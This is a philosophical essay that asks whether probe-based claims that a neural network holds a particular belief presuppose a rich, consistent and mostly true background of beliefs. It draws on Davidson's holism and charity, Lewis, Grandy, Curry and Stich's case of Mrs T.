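# Whether attributing beliefs to neural networks presupposes a largely consistent background of beliefs

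## What the question asks

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nothing can have one belief without having many others, and that most of those others must be true and consistent with one another. He was writing about people and animals, but his argument may also apply to claims that artificial intelligence researchers now make about neural networks. These researchers train small classifiers on a network's internal states and use the output to report that the network has a single, particular belief or goal. It is an open question whether such a report can be true, justified or useful if the network lacks the background of beliefs that Davidson described.

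A researcher might give a language model the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", record the numbers the model computes while processing it, and pass those numbers to a classifier, which returns "true". What else must be true of the model before the researcher can say it believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris?

### How a probe reads a network

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word in a text. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model given "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". The model's weights are its adjustable settings. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable in future. Fine-tuning is a further round of training that adjusts the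 weights again, often towards answers that human raters preferred. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. Activations are the numbers that the model computes for each input, layer by layer, to reach its prediction.

A probe is a separate classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, start from sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", label each as true or false, and record the activations at the end of each sentence. They then look for a list of coefficients *w*, one for each activation, such that the formula

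p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

gives a value near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones. Here *h* is the list of activations, less their average over the training sentences. The probe never receives the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein liken it to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person takes a claim to be true. Such probes can do well on sentences outside their training set: in *Social Priors* (2026), one probe scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 new statements in each of 15 models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of true from false.

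The labels in this procedure record whether the sentences are true, not what the model believes, which nobody knew beforehand. So when the probe returns "true" for the Eiffel Tower sentence, the result is primarily a good guess about the Eiffel Tower, based on the model's activations. Turning it into a claim about the model's beliefs requires further premises, which may have to include that the model has the background of beliefs Davidson describes.

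### Belief, desire and content

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude of taking something to be the case. The word doesn't imply faith or hesitation; one example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) is the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. What someone takes to be the case is a proposition, roughly what a sentence expresses, and this proposition is the content of the belief. Beliefs and desires are both propositional attitudes, and they can have the same content. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal. A supposition made for the sake of argument can also have the same content as a belief. So finding that some state of a model has the content that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris doesn't yet show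 that the model believes it.

On the usual account, belief differs from the other attitudes in what it does. Believing something typically disposes a person to act as if it were true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. But how a person acts on a belief depends on what else she believes and wants. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she also thinks that umbrellas keep rain off and would rather stay dry. Similarly, if a user asks the model where to fly to see the tower, a state with the content that the tower is in Paris leads to the answer "Paris" only in combination with other states. These might include one with the content that people see a tower by going to where it stands, and something that works like the aim of answering the question. Most philosophers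 would grant this much. Davidson goes further and claims that the surrounding beliefs are necessary for having the belief at all, not only for acting on it.

Beliefs also come in degrees. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true), and philosophers often explain it by bets. A person with credence 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it is. Philosophers dispute how credence relates to plain belief. Some say that the holder of one ticket in a large fair lottery may have credence 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open. The probe's output also lies between 0 and 1, but it is an estimate of the probability that the sentence belongs with the true ones, not the model's credence. It doesn't show whether the model would act on those odds.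 Researchers can't find out by offering the model bets because, as Herrmann and Levinstein remark, a language model can't collect winnings.

A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, and they call a belief occurrent while it is active, as when the same person answers a quiz question about France. Chalmers applies the distinction to networks, saying that activations encode occurrent attitudes and weights encode dispositional ones. If he is right, the probe reads at most an occurrent state, which the model is in because somebody has just given it the sentence. Davidson's background would be almost wholly dispositional, since nobody thinks about France, ironwork and tourism all at once. One reading of one sentence therefore cannot show whether the background is there. To look for it, researchers have to run many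 more sentences through the model or study its weights.

The question is partly about how to use the word "belief". Chalmers proposes to speak of "generalized" propositional attitudes, which require much less than human belief does. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its target. Someone who adopts this usage can say that the model has a belief-like state about the tower without deciding whether it has a mind. But less follows from attributing such a state than from attributing a belief in the ordinary sense. People who read "the model believes that the tower is in Paris" will expect the model to give matching travel advice, to deny that the tower is in Rome, and to keep doing so when the wording changes. Whether this expectation is justified depends on the rest of the model.

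### Three requirements

Davidson held that having one belief requires a background of many others (the richness requirement), and that a believer's beliefs must be mostly consistent with one another (the consistency requirement) and mostly true (the truth requirement).

The richness requirement has force only if it covers beliefs that do not simply follow from the first one. For the belief about the Eiffel Tower, these include that Paris is a city, that a tower is a building, and that a building stands in one place at a time. Merely counting beliefs would make the requirement empty, because any belief arguably brings infinitely many others with it. As Chalmers notes, someone who believes a proposition *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for any *q*. People also have tacit beliefs, which they have never considered but would accept at once, such as Mandelbaum and Ballarini's example that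 Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States.

The consistency requirement says "mostly" because no human being would pass a stricter test. For yes-or-no beliefs it asks for approximate logical consistency. For degrees of belief the counterpart is obedience to the axioms of probability, and "coherence" covers both. A model with credence 0.9 that the tower is in Paris should have credence 0.1 that it is not, and no more than 0.9 that the tower is in Paris and Proust was French. (Herrmann and Levinstein also ask that a belief-like representation be "rich", but they mean that a single method of measurement should work for such combinations of sentences as well as for simple ones. A model could meet that standard on a narrow subject and fail the richness requirement.)

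Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should assign beliefs that are mostly true and reasonable. The truth requirement does not apply equally to every subject. It relies on plain matters, such as whether it is raining. An interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language starts with these rather than monetary policy, because the speaker is likely to be right about them. For a language model, the location of a famous monument is about as plain a matter as any.

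A system can meet some of the demands for richness, truth and consistency without meeting all three. A device that holds only the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has no false or contradictory beliefs, but it has no richness either. A language model trained only on text that places every French landmark in Italy could have a large and consistent set of beliefs about landmarks, most of them false. Another model, trained on ordinary text, might be right about most things and yet place the tower in Paris or in Lyon depending on how the user phrases the question. Truth does limit inconsistency, because at least one of any two contradictory beliefs is false, so a believer who is right about nearly everything can have few separate contradictions. But a believer can be consistent and still be wrong about most things, as the model with the relocated landmarks shows.

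### What "requires" means

Each of the three requirements has a strong, a weaker and a weakest reading, which gives nine different claims about the Eiffel Tower case. On the constitutive reading, the strongest, there is no belief without the background. On the evidential reading, there may be a belief without the background, but nobody can tell which belief it is. On the practical reading, the weakest, calling the state a belief is not useful without the background.

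| | Constitutive | Evidential | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Richness** | With no beliefs about cities or buildings, the model has no belief about the tower. | Without them, an observer cannot tell whether the state concerns the tower or just the words "Eiffel" and "Paris". | Without them, the attribution predicts almost nothing that the model will write. |
| **Consistency** | A model that puts the tower in Paris and in Rome, and is as disorderly elsewhere, believes neither. | The disorder hides which of the two it believes. | Neither attribution helps anyone to foresee the next answer. |
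| **Truth** | A model that is wrong about almost everything has no beliefs, about the tower or anything else. | Observers match states to contents by assuming that most are true, and here the method fails. | The states do not help to explain why the model performs well. |

The readings differ in what follows when a model lacks a largely consistent background of beliefs. If a constitutive claim is correct, the report "the model believes that the tower is in Paris" is false. If only the evidential claim is correct, the report may be true, but the researcher lacks the grounds to make it. On the practical reading, the report is not useful.

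It is possible to accept one of these claims and reject a closely related one. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the probe has found a state about the tower or only a trace of two words that often occur together. She tries "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon", then "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris", then a sentence that describes the tower without naming it. These tests rely on the model's other representations, of Lyon, negation and the tower's appearance, and without those she could not have found out what the state means. She may still hold that the state was already about the tower, because of how training produced it and what it does in the model, and that it would remain so if the other representations disappeared. In that case she accepts the evidential reading of richness and rejects the constitutive one. Another researcher may agree with her on every test result but hold that,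 without the other representations, the state would be a pattern of numbers about nothing in particular.

Someone might also accept one requirement and reject another, insisting that a belief about the tower needs many neighbouring beliefs but denying that they must be true. The model with the relocated landmarks supports this view. It generates advice for tourists to fly to Italy, and the natural explanation is that it falsely believes the tower is there. David Lewis, an American philosopher who worked on the same problem as Davidson, allowed for such attributions. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, his version of charity lets an interpreter attribute the errors that the interpreter would have made with the same evidence and training.

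Separating the readings has a precedent in the philosophy of mind. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) borrow William Child's distinction between two views of how belief relates to interpretability. On the constitutive view, having a belief consists in being suitably interpretable as having it. On the non-constitutive view, the two always occur together, but being interpretable as having a belief need not be what makes it the case that one has it. The non-constitutive view is still stronger than the evidential reading, which allows for beliefs that no interpreter could identify. Both allow that a reliable sign of belief need not be part of what belief is.

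Writers on language models often draw on more than one reading. Herrmann and Levinstein compare their coherence standard to the role of coherence in Davidson and Lewis, who treat it as a precondition of attributing any beliefs at all. This suggests something close to the constitutive reading. Their argument about accuracy is practical. They argue that true beliefs should help explain a model's success, and that otherwise it is not worthwhile to call its states beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also relies on a practical consideration. It adopts a pragmatic definition of belief attribution, but finds the definition hard to apply because a change of context so easily changes what a model appears to believe. A network that falls short of a practical standard like these may still have beliefs.

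### Two views of what a belief is

How strong a reading someone accepts depends a good deal on what they think a belief is. Interpretationists such as Davidson hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make rational sense of its behaviour, including what it says. For them, the internal machinery matters only through the behaviour it produces. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right causal role in inference and action, and that behaviour is evidence of that state.

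Interpretationists have a ready reason to treat a background of beliefs as constitutive, or part of what it is to have a belief, because an interpreter makes sense of behaviour by attributing many beliefs and desires at once. On their view, the probe's reading also carries much less weight. If the model's answers over many conversations made no sense as those of something that believes the tower is in Paris, a clear reading from its activations would not make up for it. Davidson restricted his interpreter to behaviour, but Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the subject. Chalmers observes that Lewis's version fits research on the internal mechanisms of AI systems, where activations are part of the evidence.

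Representationalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view of most contemporary philosophers of mind in its broad outline, makes it easier to attribute a single belief in isolation. If beliefs resemble stored sentences, one can be present whatever else is stored, and a probe that detects the sentence has detected the belief. But a stored sentence counts as a belief only if it plays "the right causal role", which requires it to be ready for use in reasoning and planning. Very little follows from "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" alone, and the model needs further premises to get from it to "fly to Paris". A representationalist can therefore hold that a state needs related states to count as a belief, even if it doesn't need them to be about the tower.

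## Davidson's argument for a background of consistent and true beliefs

Davidson developed his argument over about ten years, mainly in the essays "Radical Interpretation" (1973), "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974), "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). It amounts to four claims, though he never set it out as a list of premises.

1. A belief is the belief it is because of its place among other beliefs. This supports the richness requirement. It also supports the consistency requirement, since some of the relations between beliefs are logical ones.
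2. Someone who interprets a speaker from scratch has to work out what the speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean at the same time. This supports no requirement directly, but it creates the problem that the next claim is meant to solve.
3. The interpreter can solve that problem only by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and consistent. This supports the truth and consistency requirements on their evidential reading.
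4. If no interpreter could find a belief, there is no belief to find. This turns the evidential claims into constitutive ones.

### The dog and the oak tree

Davidson argues for the richness requirement most fully in "Rational Animals", reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). He starts with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it paws at the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm held that anyone watching would be right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

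Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree nearby. A person could believe that the cat climbed the oak without believing that it climbed the oldest tree, because they might have no opinion about the trees' ages. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog holds the second belief as well as the first, and so hard to say which of several beliefs the dog is supposed to have. A defender of Malcolm might reply that the dog simply believes, of that tree, that the cat went up it, however the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson answers that the dog must still pick out the tree somehow. If it thinks of the tree as a tree, it needs general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He gives no fixed list of these, but if the dog lacks many of them, he sees no reason to call its belief a belief about a tree.

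The belief about the cat needs a similar background. Part of it is general (cats can climb), part is particular (the cat that ran past a moment ago is still nearby), and part is logical. Davidson gets the consistency requirement from the logical part. A thought has consequences and rules out other thoughts, and he holds that a state with different consequences would be a different thought. In "Representation and Interpretation" (1990), an essay in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he imagines an interpreter who is certain that a woman believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If she then says something that seems to put Tahiti west of Honolulu, the interpreter has probably misunderstood her. She could make one such slip, but if she drew none of the usual conclusions about which island lies where, nothing would show that her belief was about directions at all. Davidson concludes in "Rational Animals"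 that "radical incoherence in belief is therefore impossible".

Davidson writes that we identify thoughts only by locating them in a dense network of related beliefs, which is a claim about how observers tell thoughts apart. In the next paragraph he writes that each belief needs a world of further beliefs "to give it content and identity", which is a claim about what the belief is. One can accept the first claim and reject the second. A sailor can fix a ship's position by its bearings from two lighthouses, but the ship would be in the same place without them. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, the best-known critics of Davidson's holism (the view that what a belief is about depends on its relations to many others), hold that he never establishes the second claim.

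### Solving for belief and meaning together

The rest of the argument concerns radical interpretation, Davidson's term for understanding a speaker with no dictionary, no translator and no earlier knowledge of what the speaker thinks. He adapted the term from W. V. Quine's "radical translation". Davidson meant it as a conceptual exercise to show how belief, desire and meaning depend on one another, not as an account of how people learn languages or understand each other in daily life.

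Interpreting a speaker is difficult because what people say depends both on what they believe and on what their words mean. Suppose a speaker utters a certain sentence whenever the coffee is ready. The sentence could mean that the coffee is ready, in which case he is right every time, or that it is *not* ready, in which case he is wrong every time. Both hypotheses fit everything he has said. The interpreter could work out the meaning if she knew his beliefs, or his beliefs if she knew the meaning, but she begins with neither.

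Davidson needed evidence that an interpreter could have before she knew what a speaker believes or what his sentences mean, and he chose the attitude of holding a sentence true. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, she may know that the speaker holds a sentence true without knowing which truth he takes it to express. She can record that he accepts the coffee sentence at eight o'clock, when the coffee is ready, and rejects it at seven, when it isn't. If she assumes that he is usually right about such things, she can infer that the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready. She wants a theory that yields a statement of this form for every sentence of his language, including sentences he has never uttered. Davidson took the design of such a theory from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to build one for formal languages.

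The interpreter relies on the assumption of truth to interpret sentences about things in view, and on the assumption of consistency to interpret the logical words. In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), Davidson uses the identity symbol as an example. Suppose the speaker accepts a sentence that joins two names, *a* and *b*, with an unknown word. Whenever he accepts that *a* has a property, he also accepts that *b* has it. The interpreter can then take the unknown word to mean "is the same thing as". This works only because the speaker draws the conclusions that follow from his beliefs. If he accepted sentences about *b* at random, his use of the word would have no pattern by which she could recognise it.

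Readers of Davidson often treat the assumptions of consistency and truth as separate principles of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls them coherence and correspondence. They can conflict, because interpreting a speaker so that one more of his beliefs is true may make him contradict something else he believes.

### Counting truths about Caesar

The name "principle of charity" comes from the philosopher Neil Wilson's 1959 article "Substances without Substrata". In Wilson's example, a man called Charles makes five assertions using the name "Caesar", and an interpreter has to work out whom he means. Wilson's rule is to choose the individual who makes the largest number of the assertions true. The obvious candidate is Julius Caesar. Another is Prasutagus, a king in Roman Britain and the husband of Boadicea.

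| What Charles asserts | If "Caesar" is Julius Caesar | If "Caesar" is Prasutagus |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar conquered Gaul | true | false |
| Caesar crossed the Rubicon | true | false |
| Caesar was murdered on the Ides of March | true | false |
| Caesar was addicted to the ablative absolute | true | false |
| Caesar was married to Boadicea | false | true |
| **Number true** | **4 of 5** | **1 of 5** |

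Julius Caesar fits four of the five assertions and Prasutagus fits one, so the interpreter concludes that Charles has a false belief about Julius Caesar's marriage. She can tell whom the mistake is about only because of the other four assertions. If Charles had made only the last assertion, Prasutagus would have been the better fit, and she would have credited Charles with a true belief about a British king. If he had made only the first and the last, the candidates would have tied, and the rule would not have settled which man he meant. Whether the same sentence expresses a false belief, a true belief or nothing definite therefore depends on what else Charles holds true. Davidson generalises this in "Thought and Talk", where he writes that there must be "endless true beliefs about the subject matter" before anything can become the subject of a belief, even a false one.

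The example can also show why inconsistency matters. Suppose Charles also denies each of his five sentences. Whoever Caesar may be, exactly one of each sentence and its denial is true, so Julius Caesar, Prasutagus and every other candidate score five out of ten. The interpreter then has no evidence for choosing among them. If Charles had contradicted only one of his sentences, the interpreter could still have used the other four.

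Wilson's case is much easier than radical interpretation because Charles speaks the interpreter's language except for one name, whereas a radical interpreter also has to discover what "conquered" and "Gaul" mean. Counting true assertions also gives them all equal weight, although some mistakes are much easier to make than others, and it doesn't work if a believer has infinitely many beliefs. Davidson's own formula is to optimise agreement between speaker and interpreter, which allows the interpreter to weigh beliefs as well as count them.

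The same reasoning applies to the language model that learned from text placing every French landmark in Italy. If its output connects "Italy" with the Eiffel Tower but also with Rome, Sicily and the Pope, the interpreter should say that it is wrong about the landmarks. But suppose the text had moved everything French to Italy, so that the model also connected "Italy" with Paris, the Loire and Bastille Day. Interpreting "Italy" as the model's word for France would then make more of its output true, and the interpreter should attribute ordinary beliefs expressed in unusual vocabulary. Davidson protects the truth requirement against apparent counterexamples in this way, by taking a person's many apparent errors about a thing as evidence that the person is thinking of something else.

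### Reasonable errors

In his own paper called "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis lets the interpreter use every physical fact about a person, whom he calls Karl, including everything that has happened to him. Lewis asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. The interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs he ought to have given his history, whether or not they are true. If someone learned from a bad schoolbook that Caesar married Boadicea, Lewis's interpreter should expect that person to believe it.

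Richard Grandy proposed a related "principle of humanity" in 1973. It holds that an interpreter should assume the speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world much as the interpreter's own are, and should attribute the attitudes she would have in the speaker's circumstances. For example, a man looks at a window that a lawn sprinkler has just soaked and says "It's raining". An interpreter who wanted only to make him right might take his words to mean that there is water on the glass. On Grandy's principle, he means that it is raining and is wrong, as almost anyone at that window would be.

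These revisions weaken the truth requirement much more than the other two. Reasonable beliefs will be mostly true if the evidence is mostly good. If someone has had misleading evidence all his life, Lewis and Grandy can let most of his beliefs be false, whereas Davidson would look for a different interpretation. Lewis and Grandy still expect a believer to draw conclusions and avoid obvious contradictions, because that is part of being reasonable, and they still attribute beliefs and desires as a connected whole. A language model's evidence is largely its training text. Lewis's principle applies to that evidence fairly easily, but Grandy's is harder to use, because the interpreter has to imagine what she would believe if she had read a great deal of the internet and had never seen anything.

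### From what an interpreter can find to what there is

The argument so far concerns what an interpreter can find out. Charles might have meant Prasutagus all along and been badly confused about him, and then the best interpretation would be wrong. To rule this out, Davidson has to claim that there are no beliefs beyond those an interpreter could discover.

In three sentences of "Rational Animals", Davidson moves from an evidential claim, about when we can justifiably attribute thought, to a constitutive one, about what thought requires. He first writes that an observer must see a very complex pattern of behaviour to be justified in attributing a single thought. He then corrects this, since good reason to believe that there is such a pattern would be enough. The constitutive claim comes in the third sentence, where he adds that unless the pattern actually exists, "there is no thought". Davidson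 makes the same move in "Representation and Interpretation". After saying that we cannot recognise as thought anything too far out of line with our norms of rationality, he decides that it would be better to say that it is not thought.

Davidson openly assumes that, in favourable circumstances, an observer can tell what someone believes. This assumption connects the two readings and makes the argument valid. If a creature has a belief, a well-placed interpreter could discover it. She could discover it only if the creature's beliefs formed a rich, mostly true and mostly consistent pattern. So the creature has a belief only if its beliefs form such a pattern.

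Davidson denies that the assumption commits him to verificationism, which ties the meaning of a claim to the ways of checking it. He doesn't say what evidence would be enough to establish that someone has a thought, and he doesn't reduce thoughts to behaviour. He also grants that people usually know their own thoughts without observing anything. But his argument needs every belief to be discoverable, and in "Rational Animals" he explicitly leaves the assumption undefended. Interpretationists can easily accept the assumption, because they think having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* says that Davidson invariably takes this approach, asking what belief is by taking up the position of a radical interpreter. Representationalists have no such reason to accept the assumption. If a belief is an internal state with a certain causal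 role, a creature might have such a state even if its other states were too few or too disorderly for anyone to identify it.

Roskies makes a similar complaint in *Davidson on Believers*. She thinks Davidson conflates what evidence would show that a creature has beliefs with what makes it possible for the creature to have them. She points out that a rash is evidence of Lyme disease, although some people with rashes don't have the disease and some people with the disease have no rash. Davidson also held that mental states are physical states of the believer. Roskies argues that someone who believes this should expect several kinds of evidence for mental states, including evidence about internal structure.

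Davidson sometimes keeps the two questions separate, allowing that an attribution of belief can pass every practical test and still fail the constitutive one. He says that someone who knows nothing about engineering may have no better way to explain the path of a heat-seeking missile than to suppose that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that it can. Davidson allows that this observer may be justified, but insists that he is wrong. The desire and the beliefs were those of the missile's designers, and the missile has no potential for the wide range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have. He takes a similar view of dogs. We can go on explaining their behaviour by attributing beliefs to them, since we often have no better method, while holding that they have none.

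### Language and surprise

Davidson thought that the necessary pattern of behaviour exists only in creatures with a language. He argued that nobody can have beliefs without having the *concept* of belief, and that this concept requires language. He illustrated the first claim with surprise. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty, is surprised because he notices that what he believed was false. To notice this, he needs the idea that a belief can be right or wrong about a world that doesn't depend on it. Davidson suggested that people get this idea by talking to each other about the same objects, much as a surveyor finds the distance of an object by sighting it from two places. He admitted that he could not show this was the only way to get it.

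Roskies replies that the argument fails however one understands "the concept of belief". Psychologists often test for it by asking whether a child can predict what someone with a false belief will do, and on the usual view children pass at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. If having the concept only means grasping that one could be wrong about how things are, then babies without language seem to have it. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants watched one toy and then another go behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies counts this as surprise. The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because Davidson distinguished being surprised from being startled, and a baby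 might look longer without thinking about its own earlier belief.

The disagreement about language does not affect the richness requirement. If Roskies is right, Malcolm's dog may have beliefs, but her argument does not show that it could have just one.

### Irrational believers

People contradict themselves and act against their own judgement, so the consistency requirement has to allow for both. Davidson discusses the problem in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), using a case from Freud. A man walking in a park trips over a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will fall. On the tram home he thinks the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. He has a reason for everything he does. But suppose he also thinks that, all things considered, the danger isn't worth the trouble of going back, and goes back anyway. On Davidson's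 view, explaining an action means showing that it was reasonable in light of the person's beliefs and desires, but going back was unreasonable in light of the man's own.

Davidson's solution, which he also credits to Freud, is that the mind contains several partly independent structures of beliefs and desires. Within each structure, the states give reasons for one another. A state in one structure may cause a state in another without being a reason for it, as one person's wish may cause someone else to act. Similarly, he thinks people sometimes believe each of two contradictory propositions by keeping them apart, but never believe the contradiction itself. A man who deceives himself about his health may believe that he is ill and also believe that he is well, without believing that he is both.

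This account uses consistency to explain inconsistency, because only the connections among beliefs make them a structure. In "Rational Animals" Davidson describes irrationality as a disturbance of reason, possible only in someone who is largely rational. The account can be applied to the model that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris or in Lyon depending on how the user phrases the question. If the Lyon answer came with matching answers about the river, the airport and the distance from Marseille, an interpreter could attribute two separate bodies of belief to the model. If every rephrasing produced a new city with no matching answers, there would be no second body of belief. Philosophers who defend fragmentation have developed the idea of separate bodies of belief well beyond Davidson. Under Davidson's proposal, an interpreter could explain away any contradiction by adding another division, so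 she needs some ground for the division apart from the contradiction itself.

### Attributing beliefs for other reasons

Davidson assumes that an interpreter's overriding aim is to make sense of the speaker as a rational being. In "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" he writes that any theory of someone's attitudes is "necessarily governed by concern for consistency and general coherence with the truth". Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, accepts that beliefs exist in relation to interpretation but denies that interpretation has any such built-in aim.

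In Curry's example, a priest and a deacon disagree about whether a woman in their parish believes in the resurrection. She has said in Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing", but she attends mass every Sunday and recites the creed. The deacon takes her at her word and concludes that she doesn't believe. The priest concludes that she does, because he regards taking part in the life of the church as the best sign of belief. Curry stipulates that the two men agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. Davidson would say that one of them must be mistaken, since the most charitable interpretation settles what she believes. Daniel Dennett, another interpretationist, would ask instead whose attributions predict her behaviour better. Curry thinks both men may be right, because the woman believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model of that belief but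 not relative to the deacon's.

In support, Curry cites psychological research suggesting that people learn to attribute beliefs differently in different cultures, and that they have more detailed models of the beliefs of people in their own group. People also attribute beliefs for many purposes besides understanding, including to predict others, to judge them, to keep them in line and to make an impression. Someone who wants to put a suspicious stranger in his place has no obvious reason to look for the interpretation that makes the stranger most rational.

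If Curry is right, interpretationists lose their main reason for treating truth and consistency as constitutive of belief, because charity would be only one norm among several. The example is a much weaker objection to the idea that a belief needs a background. The priest and the deacon differ over a single belief, and Curry expects them to agree about the vast majority of what the woman believes. They also share a language with her, and Davidson could reply that they relied on charity long before they began to argue, when they took her word "Easter" to mean Easter. The objection is strongest against his view that there is always one correct answer about what someone believes. On Curry's account, an engineer who wants to predict a model's output and a court that wants to assign blame for it might correctly attribute different beliefs to the same model.

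### What Davidson wrote about machines

Davidson applied his argument to computers in two essays that appeared together in 1990. In "Representation and Interpretation" he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not think, whatever its origin or material. If a friend turned out to be made of silicon chips, he would not change his mind about the friend's mental powers. But he thinks computers lack the necessary background. A computer may print out that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30 in the morning, but it doesn't *know* this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. A chess program doesn't want to win, because wanting to win requires some idea of what winning is in general, and other desires that can compete with this one. Until a system contains much of the basic information that people have, Davidson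 allows that information and goals are represented in it but denies that the system itself has them.

That distinction closely fits the probe. A classifier that returns "true" for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" may show that the model represents the tower's location, but Davidson would still ask whether the model has the surrounding beliefs. He thought the missing facts about Turin and Tuesdays would be easy enough to add, and that the rest could be added in principle. A large language model can already answer questions about flights, cities and days of the week, so it is missing far less of this background than the computers he had in mind.

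"Turing's Test" adds a different kind of demand, which concerns how words connect with the world. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed replacing the question whether machines can think with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In Davidson's simpler version, the interrogator faces one machine and has to decide whether it is thinking. He grants that sensible answers in good English show that there is thought behind them somewhere, but it might be the programmer's. From the messages alone, the interrogator cannot tell what connects the machine's words with things in the world, and so cannot tell whether the machine means anything by them. Davidson would therefore let her watch the machine deal with objects that she can see too.

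Even that isn't enough, because he holds that meaning depends on history. Suppose there were animals called cogs that looked exactly like dogs, and someone had learned the word "dog" only from cogs. That person would be mistaken in calling a dog a "dog", because the word as they use it means cog. Davidson concludes that a computer that has never had contact with dogs can't mean dog by "dog", and that there is no reason to think it means anything. A machine could think only if it had a suitable history and resembled a person physically in important ways, though he leaves open how much resemblance is necessary. He adds that it makes most sense to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as in a growing child. This is hard to reconcile with "Rational Animals", where he says there is a dramatic difference between having some propositional attitudes and having none.

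Davidson's demand for a causal history is independent of his demand for a background of beliefs. A model trained only on text could have a vast and perfectly consistent set of states about Paris and still lack the required history. Whether it meets this demand depends on what sort of contact counts. In "Representation and Interpretation" Davidson says that a thought about squid must "somehow" trace back causally to squid. Text by people who have seen squid might provide such a link. But he also requires the thinker itself to have interacted with things of that sort, and a model trained only on text has not.

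He also doubted that anyone could read a machine's thoughts from its inner workings. Someone who copied a person molecule by molecule would know everything about the copy's physics but might have no idea what it was thinking. To explain this, Davidson imagines counting animals as he falls asleep, having forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat". He can still list the goats as animals 3, 9, 10 and 11, but the list doesn't tell him how to classify the next animal. He thought physical descriptions may likewise let us list cases of a belief without telling us how to identify the next one. A probe does better than such a list because it also sorts statements outside its training set. Davidson could accept this as a rough correlation, but he held that the only way to tell whether a device has beliefs is to try to interpret its behaviour as we interpret a person's.

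## Whether a single state can have content on its own

Davidson argued for the richness requirement using the example of a dog that may never have had any beliefs about trees. The philosopher Stephen Stich used the case of a person who once had the relevant beliefs and lost them.

### Mrs T

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983), Stich describes Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her deeply, and in her sixties she still often told the story. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed unimpaired. She forgot how long a president's term lasts, and later what a president does. A few weeks before she died, she could still answer that McKinley was assassinated when asked what had happened to him, but she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an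 assassination was, or what dying was.

Stich asked people whether Mrs T, at that point, believed that McKinley was assassinated, and almost all of them said no. He used this answer against the view that a belief is an internal sentence whose identity depends on its causal potential. A sentence's causal potential is what it would do in combination with other states, including states the person doesn't have. Stich supposes that the illness erased Mrs T's memories and changed nothing else. If someone restored them, the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" would again lead her to conclude that McKinley is dead. Its causal potential is the same as before, so on this view she still has the belief. Representationalists, who hold that a belief needs the right causal role, therefore have to decide whether it is enough that a state could play that role if the other states were present, or whether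 those states must actually be present.

Many people are in Mrs T's position on some subject. Stich's eight-year-old son could assert that E = mc², but Stich was strongly inclined to think that the boy's belief differed radically from a physicist's. To share the physicist's belief, the boy would mainly have to acquire many related beliefs.

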